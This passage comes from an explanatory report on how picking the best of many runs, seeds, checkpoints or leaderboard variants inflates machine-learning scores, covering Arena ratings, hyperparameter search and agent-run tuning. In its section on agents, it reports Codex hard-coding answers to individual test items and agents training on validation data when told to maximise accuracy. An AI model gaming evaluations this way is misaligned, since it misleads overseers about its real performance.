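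The answer also depends on what counts as a new test. The correlation of 0.46 applies if a new version of MMLU would contain different questions on the same subjects. When Yang and Chen also let the mix of subjects vary, the correlation rose to 0.92, because a change of subjects tends to help or hurt all five models together. To estimate the bias from one test set, a developer has to decide which case is closer to the intended use.

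The developer doesn't need such estimates if the winner is scored again on data that had no part in the choice. The new error is independent of the old one and averages zero, so the expected score is *θ + cτ²/√(τ² + σ²)*. In the first example, the winner scored 1.72 points above the recipe's average on the validation set and should score 0.34 above it on the test set. Those 0.34 points are a real gain, so the test score is unbiased for the chosen model but too high as an estimate for the recipe.

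Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the drop on public leaderboards, where the candidates are models from different developers. For each of 14 benchmarks, they randomly split the tasks into two halves 200 times, each time ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. The winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks, compared with 1.43 for the runner-up and 1.23 for the fifth-place model. Halving the tasks makes the bias about 1.4 times as large as on the full leaderboard.

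### Ten seeds on 2,047 datasets

Simon Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* measures how picking the best seed changes a model's score on tabular datasets with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. The median dataset has about 1,900 rows. Roth scored models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For 1,965 of the datasets, Roth compared the best score over 5 to 100 seeds with the average over the same seeds.

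The difference was zero for logistic regression, however many seeds Roth tried, because this method has a single best solution for a given dataset and finds it with any seed. Random forests, which combine many decision trees grown with some randomness, did show a difference. The table lists this difference next to *c* from the formula.

| Seeds tried | Best minus average (AUC) | *c* | Difference divided by *c* |
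|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 1.16 | 0.0103 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 1.54 | 0.0104 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 1.97 | 0.0107 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 2.25 | 0.0107 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 2.51 | 0.0104 |

If the formula holds, the last column is the standard deviation of the scores between seeds and should not change with the number of seeds. It hardly changes, so the formula describes well how the winner's lead grows, but we can't tell from these figures alone how much of that lead is real.

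In another experiment in the same paper, the advantage of the best of ten seeds was 0.045, almost three times the 0.016 in the table. Roth does not explain the gap, but the methods rule out two possible causes. Averaging over both kinds of model would give a figure below 0.016, because logistic regression contributes only zeros. The choice of datasets cannot explain the gap either. If the 0.045 covers all 2,047 datasets, the 82 missing from the table would need an average difference of more than 0.7, far more than a seed could cause.

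The remaining possible explanation is the way each experiment scored its runs. By the formula, an advantage of 0.045 implies a standard deviation of about 0.029 between scores, compared with 0.0105 in the table. In the experiment behind the table, logistic regression scored the same with every seed, so the seed cannot have changed how the rows were split between training and testing. If the seed did change the split in the other experiment, each score would also depend on how easy its test rows happened to be. That would widen the spread and explain the difference, though nothing in the paper confirms this. For a developer who keeps the data split fixed and changes only the seed, 0.016 is the better estimate of the advantage.

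Even that average may be high for a typical dataset. In a separate check of measurement noise, Roth found a median standard deviation of 0.0027 between seeds for random forests, which would put the best of ten runs about 0.004 above their mean. A minority of datasets with much larger spreads probably pulls the average up.

The choice of figure affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Roth also picked the best of ten configurations by their test scores, which gave an advantage of 0.040 over a configuration chosen at random. Roth attributes about 90% of this advantage to noise at typical dataset sizes. The noise estimate behind that percentage comes from the experiment with the higher seed figure. Replacing it with 0.016 would lower the share to roughly 40%. The calculation also assumes that all seeds produce equally good models, so that *τ* is zero and the whole seed advantage is bias.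 Roth lists this assumption as untested. It was nearly true of Jordan's fully trained image networks and clearly false for the larger BERT.

The contrast between seeds and configurations is clearer on large datasets. With 100,000 rows, picking the best of ten seeds gained 0.003, while picking the best of ten configurations gained 0.035. More data reduces *σ* for both, but the configurations include different types of model, some of which really are better for a given dataset, and more data does not remove those differences.

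How quickly the seed advantage shrinks is less certain. The advantage was 0.059 at 2,000 rows and 0.007 at 5,000, an eightfold drop. The square-root rule predicts a drop by a factor of only 1.6. But the first figure comes from 239 datasets with at least 2,000 rows and the second from 152 datasets with at least 10,000, so the change of datasets may explain much of the drop. Between 500 and 2,000 rows, with the same datasets, the advantage barely fell, from 0.060 to 0.059.

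### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which one language model's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. The ratings use a chess-style scale, on which a model rated 11 points above another should win about 51.6% of their contests, and one rated 100 points above should win 64%.

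In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies tested many unreleased models on the Arena under false names and published the rating of only one. They sampled contests between January and March 2025 and identified 27 such variants from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also submits models to the Arena.

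Singh and colleagues apply the best-of-*K* argument to votes instead of test items. A rating based on a limited number of votes contains some luck, so the highest of several ratings is too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good. The Bradley–Terry calculation assumes that each rating is an unbiased estimate, and a company that reports only its best result breaks that assumption. They also simulated the size of the effect. In their summary, they report that testing ten variants adds about 100 points to the best rating, but in the main text they report that testing 20 adds about 50. By the formula, the standard deviation between ratings would have to be about 65 points to produce the first figure and about 27 to produce the second. The simulated gain therefore depends heavily on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

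LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes this objection, saying that the simulated spread was arbitrary and had no connection with real Arena data. LMArena calculated that testing 50 variants inflates the winner's rating by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this inflation falls to zero as new votes arrive. It said that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for.

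A rough calculation gives a bias of the same order of magnitude as the 11 points. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents with well-established ratings, a model's rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants would then be rated about 14 points too high. With fewer votes, the bias is larger. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which were rated 1052 and 1069, each plus or minus roughly 20 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 21 points too high.

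Four other models stood between the two identical copies on the leaderboard. LMArena correctly answered that the confidence intervals overlap and that the gap is ordinary statistical noise. This does not answer the objection, because a company that may discard the lower rating benefits from that noise. For two copies measured this precisely, the expected gain from keeping the higher rating is about 6 points.

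New votes remove this part of the advantage, but only gradually if the rating still includes the old ones. A model chosen on 2,000 votes would still have half of its original bias after 2,000 more. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to mark the model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

The rest of the dispute concerns real differences between variants. Companies normally submit variants that differ from one another. Near the end of development they often have several candidates, trained somewhat differently, that are good at different things. Singh and colleagues tested two such candidates for one of Cohere's models that had both done well in internal tests. The candidates were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. If the two were equally good, noise would produce a gap at least this large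 only about 3% of the time, so part of the difference is probably real. A single pair is weak evidence of how much variants usually differ, and the researchers had no access to the ratings of Meta's 27 variants.

If the differences are real, LMArena is right that the winner's rating will hold up under new votes and that users get a model Arena voters prefer. Singh and colleagues object to the comparison between companies. In another of their simulations, a company whose models are worse on average tests several in private and publishes the best, which then outranks the only model from a stronger competitor. More votes would not correct this, since the chosen model may well be better than the competitor's, but the ranking is misleading about which company generally builds better models. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time,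 and publishing all their ratings, either of which would address this problem.

Related variants also give a company fewer chances to be lucky than the same number of independent ones. Yang and Chen calculated how large a lead over a competitor must be to count as evidence, at the usual 5% level, that a company has a better model. A company that tested only one variant needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors. A company that tested 27 needs 2.90, using a correction that holds however similar the variants are. If the scores of those 27 variants have a correlation of 0.42, the company needs 2.77, the same as if it had tested 19 independent variants. If the correlation is 0.86, it needs 2.31, the same as for five independent variants. Outsiders cannot tell which threshold applies, because the losing variants and their scores stay private.

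### How often the leader is the best model

Selection also affects rankings where nobody hides results. Xu and colleagues examined a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, with results for 173 systems. Two systems tied for first place with 79.2%. To estimate the selection bias, they repeatedly drew samples of about 270 tasks, found the system that did best on each sample, and compared its score there with its score on all 500 tasks. They scaled the average difference to the full test and estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

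The estimate ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. It covers only luck in the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues treated each system's recorded answers as fixed, so luck in sampling those answers would add to it.

The order at the top was also unstable. In the repeated samples, the two joint leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed system came first 26.4% of the time. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests more directly whether the top-ranked model is the best one. It draws new sets of questions using data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable language models. The listed leader was truly the best model in 0% to 58% of cases, depending on the task. A reader would need a list of 8 to 35 candidates to be 95% sure of including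 the best model.

The leader may still be a good model even if this figure is low. When many models are nearly tied, the leader is seldom the very best, but it may be only slightly worse than the best. Yang and Chen found such near-ties throughout an earlier version of the same leaderboard. They compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different organisations, and in 391 of them the lead was too small to count as evidence of a real difference, even assuming each organisation had tested only the model it submitted. The first-place model's lead was one of the three exceptions. In the simplest version of their calculation, that lead would still count as evidence if the developer had privately tested 13 to 17 variants, depending on how similar they were, but probably not if it had tested 27.

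## How do tuning and repeated retraining add to the developer's freedom?

Developers usually vary the training recipe as well as the seed, looking for hyperparameters that work better. This tuning gives them freedom that choosing among seeds does not, because they decide which recipes to try and can use the scores of earlier runs to choose the next one.

### How hyperparameter search works

A developer can search for hyperparameter settings by hand, on a grid or at random. In a manual search, they train a model, look at the result, change a setting and train again. In a grid search, they list a few values for each hyperparameter and train a model for every combination. Five values for each of three hyperparameters require 125 runs, and a fourth hyperparameter raises that to 625. In a random search, they choose a probability distribution for each hyperparameter and draw new settings for every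 run. 125 runs then cover 125 different learning rates instead of five, which helps if the learning rate matters much more than the other settings.

The developer still has to specify which hyperparameter values to search, using a list for a grid search or distributions for a random search. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, call these inputs hyper-hyperparameters. They point out that researchers often take them from well-known older papers and seldom justify them in print.

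### Hyperparameter deception

The range searched can decide which of two algorithms looks better. Cooper and colleagues demonstrated this by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with three optimisers, which are algorithms that update a network's weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, using one learning rate for all of them. The heavy-ball method adds momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous ones. Adam also adapts the step size to each weight.

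The first search copied a much-cited earlier study. It tried learning rates at powers of two and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and both SGD and the heavy-ball method beat Adam. The second search also varied a setting of Adam's called *ε*, and Adam then did about as well as the other two. A researcher who ran only one of these searches could honestly report that SGD is better than Adam, or that it isn't, depending on which search they ran. Error bars would not have revealed the problem, because they show variation within a search but not the effect of choosing what to search.

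The formula for Adam helps to explain the reversal. At each step it changes a weight by

*−α m / (√v + ε)*,

where *α* is the learning rate, *m* is a running average of the weight's gradient and *v* is a running average of the squared gradient. Normally *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If *ε* is much larger than *√v*, the change is close to *−(α/ε) m*, which is ordinary momentum with a learning rate of *α/ε*. A wide enough search over *α* and *ε* therefore includes a near copy of the heavy-ball method, and a well-tuned Adam should not do much worse than that. The first search left those versions of Adam out.

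Cooper and colleagues call the problem hyperparameter deception, although it can happen without any intent to deceive. To define a defence, they imagine a demon who chooses the search ranges and seeds, can delete results, and has a computing budget of *t*. A way of drawing conclusions is safe if the demon cannot, within that budget, reliably reach "A beats B" with one strategy and "A does not beat B" with another. They propose a defended version of random search.

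1. Run *K × R* independent trials with settings drawn from one distribution.

2. Split the trials into *R* groups of *K*.

3. Draw a conclusion from each group in the usual way, by looking at the best runs.

4. Accept the conclusion only if all *R* groups agree, and otherwise conclude nothing.

The guarantee assumes that no setting is more than *e*<sup>γ</sup> times as probable under one allowed search distribution as under another. The defence then works if *R* is at least *√(t e*<sup>γK</sup>*/K)*. Because *R* grows only with the square root of *t*, an honest researcher can in principle hold off a demon who has far more computing time. However, the number of trials the researcher needs depends heavily on *γ*. With groups of ten trials and a demon who can run 1,000, the researcher needs 17 groups, or 170 trials, if *γ* is 0.1, but nearly 15,000 trials if *γ* is 1.

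The assumption also rules out the disagreement that motivated the work. No finite *γ* covers both a search that fixes *ε* at its default and one that draws it from a wide range, so someone must first decide which ranges are reasonable. Cooper and colleagues suggest widening a range until performance starts to fall, and explaining the choice. Even then, the method guarantees only that allowed searches will not contradict each other, and they could all agree on a false conclusion.

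They loosened the rule for their own test. They ran 200 random trials per optimiser, repeatedly drew small samples of the results, and took a majority verdict from each sample. Of these verdicts, 78.8% went against the claim that SGD beats Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would reject the claim, while one who requires 80% would reach no conclusion, so the threshold is another choice that affects the outcome.

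### Unequal tuning

People who propose a new method usually compare it with older ones, known as baselines, and often tune the new method more thoroughly. They may do this without meaning to mislead, since they know their own method well and the baseline comes with published settings that seem good enough.

Tuning a new method more than the baseline can give it a large lead even if the two are equally good. Suppose the scores of different settings have a standard deviation of one point for both methods, and the researcher tries 50 settings of the new method and five of the baseline. By the formula for the best of several runs, the winning scores average 2.25 and 1.16 points above the mean, so the new method leads by about 1.1 points.

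A fresh test set removes only the part of this lead that comes from luck. If half of the variance in scores reflects real differences between settings, a lead of about 0.55 points remains, because the researcher has found better settings for the new method. The test scores then fairly compare the two tuned models but not the two methods, since another 45 trials would probably have improved the baseline too.

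Giving both methods the same number of trials does not fully solve this. A method with more hyperparameters may need more trials to reach its best settings, while the defaults of an established method may already reflect years of tuning by other people.

Developers can also tune seeds more for one model than for another. Bethard cites a 2020 study in which Dodge and colleagues tuned the seeds of fairly simple language models and beat the published scores of more complex ones. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times with identical hyperparameters. The complex models may have had no real advantage, or the simple ones may have won because they had more chances. To find out, the researchers would have to try as many seeds with the complex models.

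### Is the seed a hyperparameter?

Bethard concludes from Dodge's result that researchers should optimise the seed like any other hyperparameter. Bethard distinguishes five uses of seeds and assigns each of the 85 surveyed papers to one of them.

| Use of seeds | Verdict | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one model | safe | 12 |
| Building an ensemble | safe | 13 |
| Measuring how sensitive training is to the seed | safe | 12 |
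| Fixing a single seed | risky | 24 |
| Comparing methods by varying only the seed | risky | 24 |

More than half of the papers (48) fall into the two risky groups. The true share is probably higher, because Bethard searched for papers that contain the phrase "random seed", and papers that never mention a seed are likely to have used just one.

The last row contradicts advice that other researchers had given. Bethard quotes Reimers and Gurevych (2017) and Crane (2018), who wanted papers to report the distribution of scores over a range of seeds instead of a single score. They treat the seed as a source of noise that should be measured and averaged out. Kirouane and Petrocheilos make the same case from their Greek experiment. They describe retraining with new seeds as a control condition that shows how much scores move when the developer changes nothing of interest, so only larger movements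 can count as effects.

One test of the two views is whether a good value stays good. A learning rate that works well will usually work well again in the next run, and slightly different rates give similar results, but neither is true of seeds. Bethard grants that there is no intuitive reason why one seed should be better than another, and when Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same seed, the new model had largely different weaknesses. Tuning the seed therefore produces one particular trained model rather than a setting that others can reuse. That model is better than the others only if runs differ in true quality, and Jordan's fully trained image networks hardly differed.

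The right way to treat the seed depends on the claim. A developer may pick the seed of one released model but should average over seeds to describe a recipe. Bethard's objection that varying only the seed gives a biased sample applies to claims about architectures, which cover every hyperparameter setting. For such claims, Bethard proposes either varying all the hyperparameters or tuning everything, including the seed, and comparing the best models. Bethard also accepts varying the seed alone when there is nothing else to vary, as is the case once the recipe is fixed, so the two sides hardly disagree on claims about recipes.

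The proposal to compare the best models also has a weakness, because an architecture's best result is not well defined unless the researcher states how many seeds they tried.

### Reusing the validation set

Tuning usually means scoring one model after another on the same validation set. If a change makes no real difference but happens to raise the score by 0.3 points, the developer keeps it and judges the next change against the inflated score. Over many rounds, the recipe becomes fitted to accidental features of the validation examples, even though no model trained on them. The number of models trained also understates the problem, because the developer would have tried different things if the scores had been different, as in Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths.

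Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard result to limit the damage. Let *M* be the number of different final models to which the feedback could have led, and *n* the number of validation examples. With probability *1 − δ*, the true error rate of every one of those models lies within

*√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)*

of its validation error. To keep *M* countable, they tell the developer only whether each new model beats the best so far. With 5,000 examples and 50 attempts, of which at most seven count as improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. In between, the number of possible sequences of answers has risen from one to about 14 million. The margin only doubles because *M* enters through its logarithm.

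Evidence from practice is more reassuring than this worst case. As Bertran and colleagues recount, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the models that had gained most on the old images should have lost much of their lead on the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In these competitions, entrants repeatedly see their score on one part of the test data, but a hidden part decides the final ranking.

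One explanation is that competing models make similar predictions, so there are fewer independent chances for one to score well by luck. Bertran and colleagues propose another explanation, that successful recipes are short. They let an AI agent tune models on eight datasets, using the validation scores as feedback. They then had its strategy summarised in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had no validation data. At 38 of 41 points in the search, the new agent's model did about as well as the original. A summary that short can hold almost no detail about particular validation examples.

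This reassurance is limited because Recht and colleagues found that reuse preserves rankings but did not show that the scores stay accurate. The validation sets in the 32-token experiment were also large, with at least 5,000 examples for the classification tasks, and with 50 examples the margin of 2.4 points would grow to 24.

Small datasets can lead to worse choices as well as inflated scores. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) define overtuning as a search replacing one configuration with another that has a better validation score but is actually worse. They reanalysed records of hyperparameter searches from seven earlier studies, judging the configurations by separate test data. About 60% of searches showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first configuration tried, so the developer would have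 done better not to tune. These shares exclude the 38.5% of all searches that had barely improved on their starting point at any stage. Results varied widely between studies, with almost no overtuning in one and overtuning in more than half of the searches in two others.

The protection disappears if the developer can see the validation examples, not just the scores. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents that access and told them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs, the agents often trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 points in these searches, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data.

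### AI agents that run the search

Agents like these now do much of the trial and error that developers used to do by hand. In March 2026, the researcher Andrej Karpathy published a small project called autoresearch, in which an agent edits a training program, runs it, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this hundreds of times. Fortune (2026) reported the objection that this resembles AutoML, the automated tuning that large laboratories had used for years. However, an agent can read papers and form hypotheses, whereas AutoML systems mostly try random variations or use evolutionary algorithms.

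An agent that keeps every apparent improvement will also keep lucky runs. In a Hacker News discussion started by simonpure, a commenter noticed that the last improvement on the project's chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. Even if 100 runs are equally good, chance alone will produce a new best score an average of about four times after the first run (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2).

The risk grows as a search goes on and real gains become scarce. *Rehearse* (2026) reports that, in the logs of one automated system, 70% of the agent's changes improved the score in the first two rounds, but 43% did from the sixth round on. Over the same period, the average gain from a successful change shrank from 3.6% to 0.3%. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that accepted five changes in a row, although it checked each one on held-out data. The system was nine points better after the third change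 but only one point better after the fifth. The paper calls the last two acceptances "coin-flips" and attributes them to the lack of a rule for stopping once the gains had levelled off.

Some developers check whether a gain could be noise. The system in *AutoScientists* (2026) estimates the standard deviation between runs of the same program and accepts a gain outright only if it exceeds two standard deviations. Smaller gains need a second run with a new seed, which must also beat the current best. If the current best has been scored accurately, these rules cut the chance of accepting a useless change from 50% to about 26%. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) goes further and credits the agent's best result only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin after retraining with new seeds.

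Another remedy is to use different data for the search and for the final choice. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) train on 80% of the available data, use 10% to guide the agents and keep 10% for choosing the winner. They cite an earlier experiment with agents in Kaggle competitions, where choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure probably overstates what better selection could achieve, because the experiment used the same test score to choose the entry and to decide whether it won a medal. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, caused the overfitting reported in earlier work. However, reserving data can also make the result worse. Schneider and colleagues describe a study of 118 datasets in which setting aside extra data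 for the final choice led to worse models.

### Twelve tasks out of fifty

Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VibeTraining-Bench*, gave six AI agents the same small language model, training data and computing power, and 16 or 24 hours per task to improve the model. In one task, the model had to do practical work in a computer terminal. The agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained two models that each solved 10 of 50 validation tasks. It then merged them by averaging their weights, 25% from the first and 75% from the second. The merged model solved 12 of the 50, and the agent kept it.

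A success rate *p* measured on *n* tasks has a standard error of *√(p(1 − p)/n)*, which is 6.0 points for 12 out of 50 (24%) and 5.7 points for 10 out of 50 (20%). If the two results were independent, their difference would have a standard error of *√(6.0² + 5.7²)*, or 8.3 points. The merged model's 4-point lead is about half that error, and the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −12 to +20 points. A test would need about 1,700 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 4 points.

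Both models attempted the same tasks, so their results are not independent. This can make the comparison more precise, because only tasks that exactly one model solved can favour either. In the best case for the merged model, it solved the same ten tasks as the other model and two more. Even then, two equally good models would produce that split in its favour one time in four.

Six of the agent's systems, including the winner, have reported scores of 10, 5, 10, 12, 10 and 5 tasks. The best score is 3.3 tasks above the average, and luck alone would produce a gap of about 3.4 if all six systems were equally good and their errors independent. One of the two systems that solved five tasks was a merge of the same two models as the winner in nearly the same proportions, 30% and 70%, so either tiny changes in the mixture have a large effect or the scores are mostly noise.

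Larger validation sets do not always settle such choices. In a software task, the agent based on Kimi-K3 chose a new model that solved 63 of 150 tasks over an old one that solved 60. The new model solved 20 tasks that the old one had failed, and failed 17 that the old one had solved. If the two models were equally good, the new one would still lead by at least three tasks about 37% of the time.

The agents' choices were still reasonable, since they had to submit something and the highest scorer is a sensible default when the alternatives cost the same to use. But the scores don't show that merging helps in general. The hidden tests, which the agents never saw, also show that a small lead in validation is weak evidence of a better model. On the terminal task, the agent based on GPT-6-Astra had the best validation result, 13 out of 50, and its model then scored 13.5% on the hidden test. Kimi-K3's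 agent had reached 12 out of 50 in validation, and its model scored 22.4%.

### What people still decide

In this benchmark, the agents decided how many models to train, what to vary, which checkpoint to keep and when to stop within the time limit. People decided what counted as success, which data the agents could use and which parts of the system they could change. Peng and colleagues also wrote the instructions, which forbade training on the validation tasks, and they allowed only one submission to the hidden test.

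Poor decisions at this level can mislead even a diligent agent. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked two agents to write a program that identifies Quran verses in imperfect transcripts of recitations. At first the researchers held no data back, and the error report printed the correct answers. In each of its three runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers into the program as answers to individual test items, which the instructions did not forbid. Anthropic's Claude Code never did this and ended with an error score about ten times as high.

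The researchers then held out 40% of the recordings, told both agents so, removed the answers from the error report and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared. On the held-out recordings, Codex's programs were slightly better at the main task, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121 for the other agent's. The researchers made all four changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

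The researchers had also designed a score in which one mistake on either of two held-out recordings that contained no recitation lowered the total by 0.5, more than the whole difference between the agents. One such mistake by Codex reversed the ranking. The researchers themselves picked the program that went into use, based on its held-out results. They acknowledge that those results are therefore no longer an independent test of it.

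People also have to judge the agents, and the result of a whole automated search depends on its random seed. *Rehearse* reports that five searches by the same ordinary loop on a forecasting problem, differing only in their seeds, reduced the error by between 31.1% and 59.9%. Peng and colleagues ran each agent once per task, and the two best averaged 38.3% and 37.1% over five tasks, so their order could easily change in a second round.

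A human developer cannot forget what they learned from the first search, but an automated agent can start again with no memory of it, so researchers can repeat the entire search and average the results. Outsiders can seldom check how a published model was selected. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had published the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

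## How do developers of language models choose the version they release?

Developers of language models rarely publish the scores of runs they decided against. The Allen Institute for AI published them for one step in making Tülu 3, a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of training. The model first imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practises tasks whose answers a program can check. The team repeated the first stage with several random seeds at two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and compared average benchmark scores. They also tried model soups, which average the weights of several runs into one model.

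| Size | Seed 42 (default) | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1011 | Best soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 59.9 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 60.2 |
| 70 billion | 71.8 | 70.0 | 72.6 | not run | not run | 72.5 |

The team took the best single run into the next stage at both sizes, for consistency. The best soup scored 0.1 points higher than the best single run at one size and 0.1 points lower at the other.

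The seed mattered much more for the larger model. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.33 points at 70 billion parameters and 0.13 at 8 billion, a tenfold difference that is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs. Luck with test items and sampled answers adds to the spread at both sizes, but it can account for no more than 0.13 points of the small model's spread. If that luck was about as small for the large model, nearly all of the winning run's 1.1-point lead over the average of the large model's three runs reflects a real difference on these benchmarks.

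Users therefore got a model that scored 0.8 points higher at this stage than the default seed's. Anyone who repeats the recipe should expect about 71.5, not 72.6. The choice of seed could also affect comparisons with other developers' models. After all three stages, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu averaged 76.2, against 74.1 for Meta's fine-tuned version of the same Llama model. That 2.1-point lead is smaller than the 2.6-point gap between the best and worst fine-tuning seeds. If that gap persists through the later stages, Tülu might have scored below Meta's model if it had started from seed 123.

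Lambert and colleagues also removed parts of the fine-tuning data one at a time to see what each contributed. Each removal lowered the small model's average score by 1.2 to 2.1 points, far more than the variation between seeds. Drops of this size would have been hard to distinguish from noise with the large model, where a comparison of two single runs would have had a standard error of about 1.9 points.

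### Benchmarks for choosing and benchmarks for checking

The averages in the table come from a development suite of twelve scores, which the team consulted throughout the project. Three measure knowledge, one measures safety, and two each measure reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. The team kept a second suite of seven benchmarks for the end and did not look at its results while deciding on data, algorithms and hyperparameters. In mathematics, for instance, the team used the benchmarks MATH and GSM8K to guide development and DeepMind Mathematics for the final check.

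Testing on an unseen suite is a stricter check than testing on new questions from the old benchmarks. New GSM8K questions would correct for luck with particular items, but a different benchmark of the same skill can also show that the developers have tuned their model to one benchmark's format or style. A low score may only mean that the new benchmark is harder, however, so the unseen suite is most useful for comparing several models.

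The team also dropped every training dataset that overlapped substantially with the unseen suite. For the development suite, they removed only the matching examples when dropping the whole dataset would have hurt performance. The unseen suite has no safety benchmark, however, so the published safety scores come from tests that had also guided development.

Ettinger and colleagues likewise set aside four benchmarks for the base versions of Olmo 3 (the models before fine-tuning) and did not test Olmo on them until after its release. Their 32-billion-parameter model matched the much larger Llama 3.1 on the mathematics benchmarks that had guided development (61.9 against 62.0), but scored 29.6 against Llama's 40.3 on the held-out one. In coding, Olmo led on both the development benchmarks (39.7 against 36.3) and the held-out one (21.8 against 11.8). One held-out benchmark per skill is weak evidence,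 and development scores influence many decisions besides the choice of a checkpoint. Still, a reader who had seen only the first mathematics comparison would probably have overrated Olmo.

### Choosing among runs and checkpoints

Selecting by seed is older than chat models. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used reward models, which predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. They trained each one with 3 to 10 different seeds, kept the version that scored best on validation data, and used it to help train the model that writes summaries. The bias in the validation score did little harm, because people judged the finished summaries.

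*GigaChat Family* (2025), by a team that builds Russian language models at the Moscow company SaluteDevices, describes a broader search. The team fine-tuned models on several versions of their data, made several runs, saved a checkpoint twice in each pass through the data, and picked the best model from all of these. The best model appeared midway through training with some versions of the data and near the end with others. The team describes the choice as a matter of heuristics that depend on specific needs, and gives no fixed rule for it.

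Users' needs can conflict. The second fine-tuned version of GigaChat's open model solved more HumanEval programming tasks than the first (37.8% against 32.9%) but fewer MATH problems (39.3% against 46.2%), so a programmer and a mathematics teacher would reasonably pick different versions.

After pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued training on higher-quality text in two parallel runs, merged the results and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoint. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours on evaluation, merging and confirming the checkpoint. After release, they continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1. They had developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it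 to the larger one. The Tülu seeds suggest this is risky, because a choice that hardly matters for a small model may matter a good deal for a large one.

In a larger project, the finished model may draw on several training runs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from 2026, describes a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. The team trained three specialists from one pretrained model: one for science and mathematics, one for programming and the use of software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. They collected and filtered answers from all three, fine-tuned a new model on the filtered answers, and finished with a short stage of reinforcement learning.

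Some of the team's runs also collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse often did not help, because the weights had become unstable many steps before anyone could see it. Instead, the team trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on good answers from the failed run and continued from there. Answers from several late checkpoints made a better starting point than answers from the last one alone, possibly because they were more varied. This method lets a developer use several checkpoints without choosing a single best one.

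Choosing a model early in training can lead to the wrong choice even when the scores are accurate. In an earlier generation of models, Microsoft AI trained two large models on about 20 trillion tokens each, one with more computer code in its data and the other with more science. The science-heavy model led on a science test at first, as small experiments had predicted, but the code-heavy model overtook it about midway through training. The team suspects the cause was two sources of science text, which contained many near-duplicates and so were less useful to a large model. If the team had stopped the code-heavy run while it was behind to save money, it would have kept the model that ended up worse at science.

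### When the scores conflict

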